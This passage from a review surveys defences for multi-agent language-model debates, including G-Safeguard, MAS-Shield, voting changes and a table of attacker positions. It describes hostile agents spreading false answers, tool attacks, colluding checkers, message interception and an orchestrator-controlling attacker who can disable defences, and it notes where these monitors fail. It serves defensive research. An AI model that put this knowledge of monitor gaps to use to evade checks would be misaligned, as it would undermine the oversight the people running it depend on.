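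*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes software that looks for patterns across the whole group of agents. After each round, the software represents the meaning of every message as a list of numbers and records who sent it to whom. A graph neural network, a type of model for analysing connected items, uses this information to estimate how likely each agent is to be compromised. The software then stops suspicious agents' messages from reaching the others.

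The researchers tested five language models in four network layouts and measured the share of agents that gave a wrong answer or behaved maliciously after three rounds. When some agents had instructions to spread false answers, G-Safeguard lowered this share by an average of 21 percentage points on common-sense questions and 22 on MMLU. Among DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star layout, the share on common-sense questions was 74% without the defence and 29% with it. It had been 25% before the agents talked, so the defence prevented nearly all of the spread.

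G-Safeguard was trained on groups of eight agents but also worked in larger groups without retraining. In a group of 65, it lowered the share from 51% to 12%.

The defence was less reliable against attacks through tools, reducing their effect by an average of 13 points. The network had learned from conversations among GPT-4o-mini agents, and the reduction was 34 points on that model but averaged only 7 on the other four. In 6 of the 20 combinations of model and layout, including all four layouts with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the attack did more damage with the defence than without it. The signs of a false answer seem to be similar across models, while the signs of a tool attack may depend more on how a particular model responds.

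Even when it works, G-Safeguard acts only after a suspicious message has reached other agents. That may be soon enough to stop a false answer from spreading over several rounds, but not to prevent harm if an agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

### Checking the checkers

A single language model that checks the agents' work can fail or fall under an attacker's control. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MAS-Shield*, use several checkers, but try to keep the cost down by using the expensive ones rarely. The defence works in three steps:

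1. It selects the most central 30% of agents, based on how many connections they have, how often they link other agents and how quickly they can reach the rest.
2. Three small models, chosen at random from a pool, each decide whether a selected agent's output looks safe. The output passes only if all three approve it.
3. If any of them objects, a panel of stronger models votes on the output.

If the panel finds a problem, the system also checks the agents that supplied the information. The design assumes that an attacker controls fewer than a third of the checkers. One dishonest small model can cause an unnecessary vote but cannot approve a bad output by itself.

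In groups of six working agents with one attacker, mixed attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 21.4 percentage points. MAS-Shield restored 19.8 of those points, hence the paper's "92.5% recovery rate".

The two-stage check also reduced false alarms. In groups without an attacker, the small models flagged between 11% and 13% of outputs, and the panel's vote cut this to between 2% and 3%. MAS-Shield added 14% to the running time without an attack and 26% with one, compared with 48% and 47% for a defence that relied on majority voting throughout.

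The number of checkers matters because a defence with only one depends on that checker being honest. On common-sense questions, accuracy averaged 91% without an attack and 67% under attack. A single honest checker raised accuracy under attack to 81%, but a single checker that colluded with the attacker lowered it to 53%.

MAS-Shield's accuracy in this comparison was 90%, but it may not have been tested against the same attack as the single checker. The single checker was tested against collusion specifically, while MAS-Shield's results for every layout are identical to those in the main test, which used a mixture of attacks.

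MAS-Shield also helps less in an ordinary debate than in a team with a clear hierarchy. In a star network, checking the most central agents gave an accuracy of 91%, compared with 86% for agents chosen at random. In a fully connected group, where all agents are equally central, both methods gave 90%.

Like debating agents, the three small models provide less protection if they make the same mistakes. In the main test, all three were Qwen-3-14B. The researchers did not test an attacker that had learned which arguments this model accepts.

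### Changing the procedure

Developers can also change the debate to give a hostile agent less opportunity to influence it. *Free-MAD*, a method published at the ACL conference in 2026, does not require agents to reach consensus. This reduces the pressure on them to conform to a majority, although a convincing false argument may still mislead them.

A more drastic change is to let agents revise their answers separately and then vote. This stops hostile messages from spreading between agents, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found it at least as accurate as debate for small models. But it also prevents agents from correcting each other, which is what makes debate useful. In experiments by Nilayam and colleagues, for example, an honest peer from another model family greatly improved some groups.

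Adding honest agents dilutes an attacker's influence while preserving the discussion. When Abedini and colleagues increased groups from four agents to eight, attacks generally succeeded less often. The benefit was smallest when the attacker was the hub of a star network, as their theory predicts. Each additional agent also makes the debate require more computation.

Running the agents on a stronger model and naming a safety lead also helped in earlier experiments, although the safety lead was tested only in teams without a hostile member.

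### Which attackers the defences cover

Most of these defences address a hostile participant, which is only one of the five positions an attacker can occupy.

| Attacker's position | Defences tested | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Screening of harmful output | Defences against a hostile minority do not apply when every agent receives the harmful request |
| Participant in the debate | Filters, training, trust scores, G-Safeguard, MAS-Shield | Only the trust scores faced an attacker that adapted to them |
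| Interceptor of messages | None directly | The altered messages may make an honest agent look hostile |
| Author of a document or tool | G-Safeguard, detection of role spoofing | An agent may act before the defence detects the problem |
| Controller of the orchestrator | None | The attacker can ignore or switch off the defence |

*AutoDefense* (2024) was an early system for defending against harmful requests from an outside user. Agents with assigned roles screened a model's output for harmful content. Role-play served as a defence here, but later attacks on debates exploited it. A filter that compares agents' answers offers little protection against a harmful request, because the most popular answer may be the harmful one.

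The warnings and vaccines do not fit neatly into the table because the attacker in the laboratory sent a message directly to one agent. They are most relevant to a hostile document, which also reaches the group through one agent. They were among the few defences tested on a dangerous action rather than a wrong answer.

An interceptor alters the messages that an honest agent receives. Trust scores or G-Safeguard might limit the damage by reducing that agent's influence, but they would not identify the attacker. Digital signatures would address this attack more directly, unless the attacker had also stolen the sender's key.

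Some defences make control of the central software even more valuable to an attacker. Whoever runs the trust system decides which agents the others should believe, and whoever runs G-Safeguard can cut off any agent's messages. MAS-Shield divides its decisions among several checkers, but some component still has to choose the checkers at random, count their votes and act on the result.
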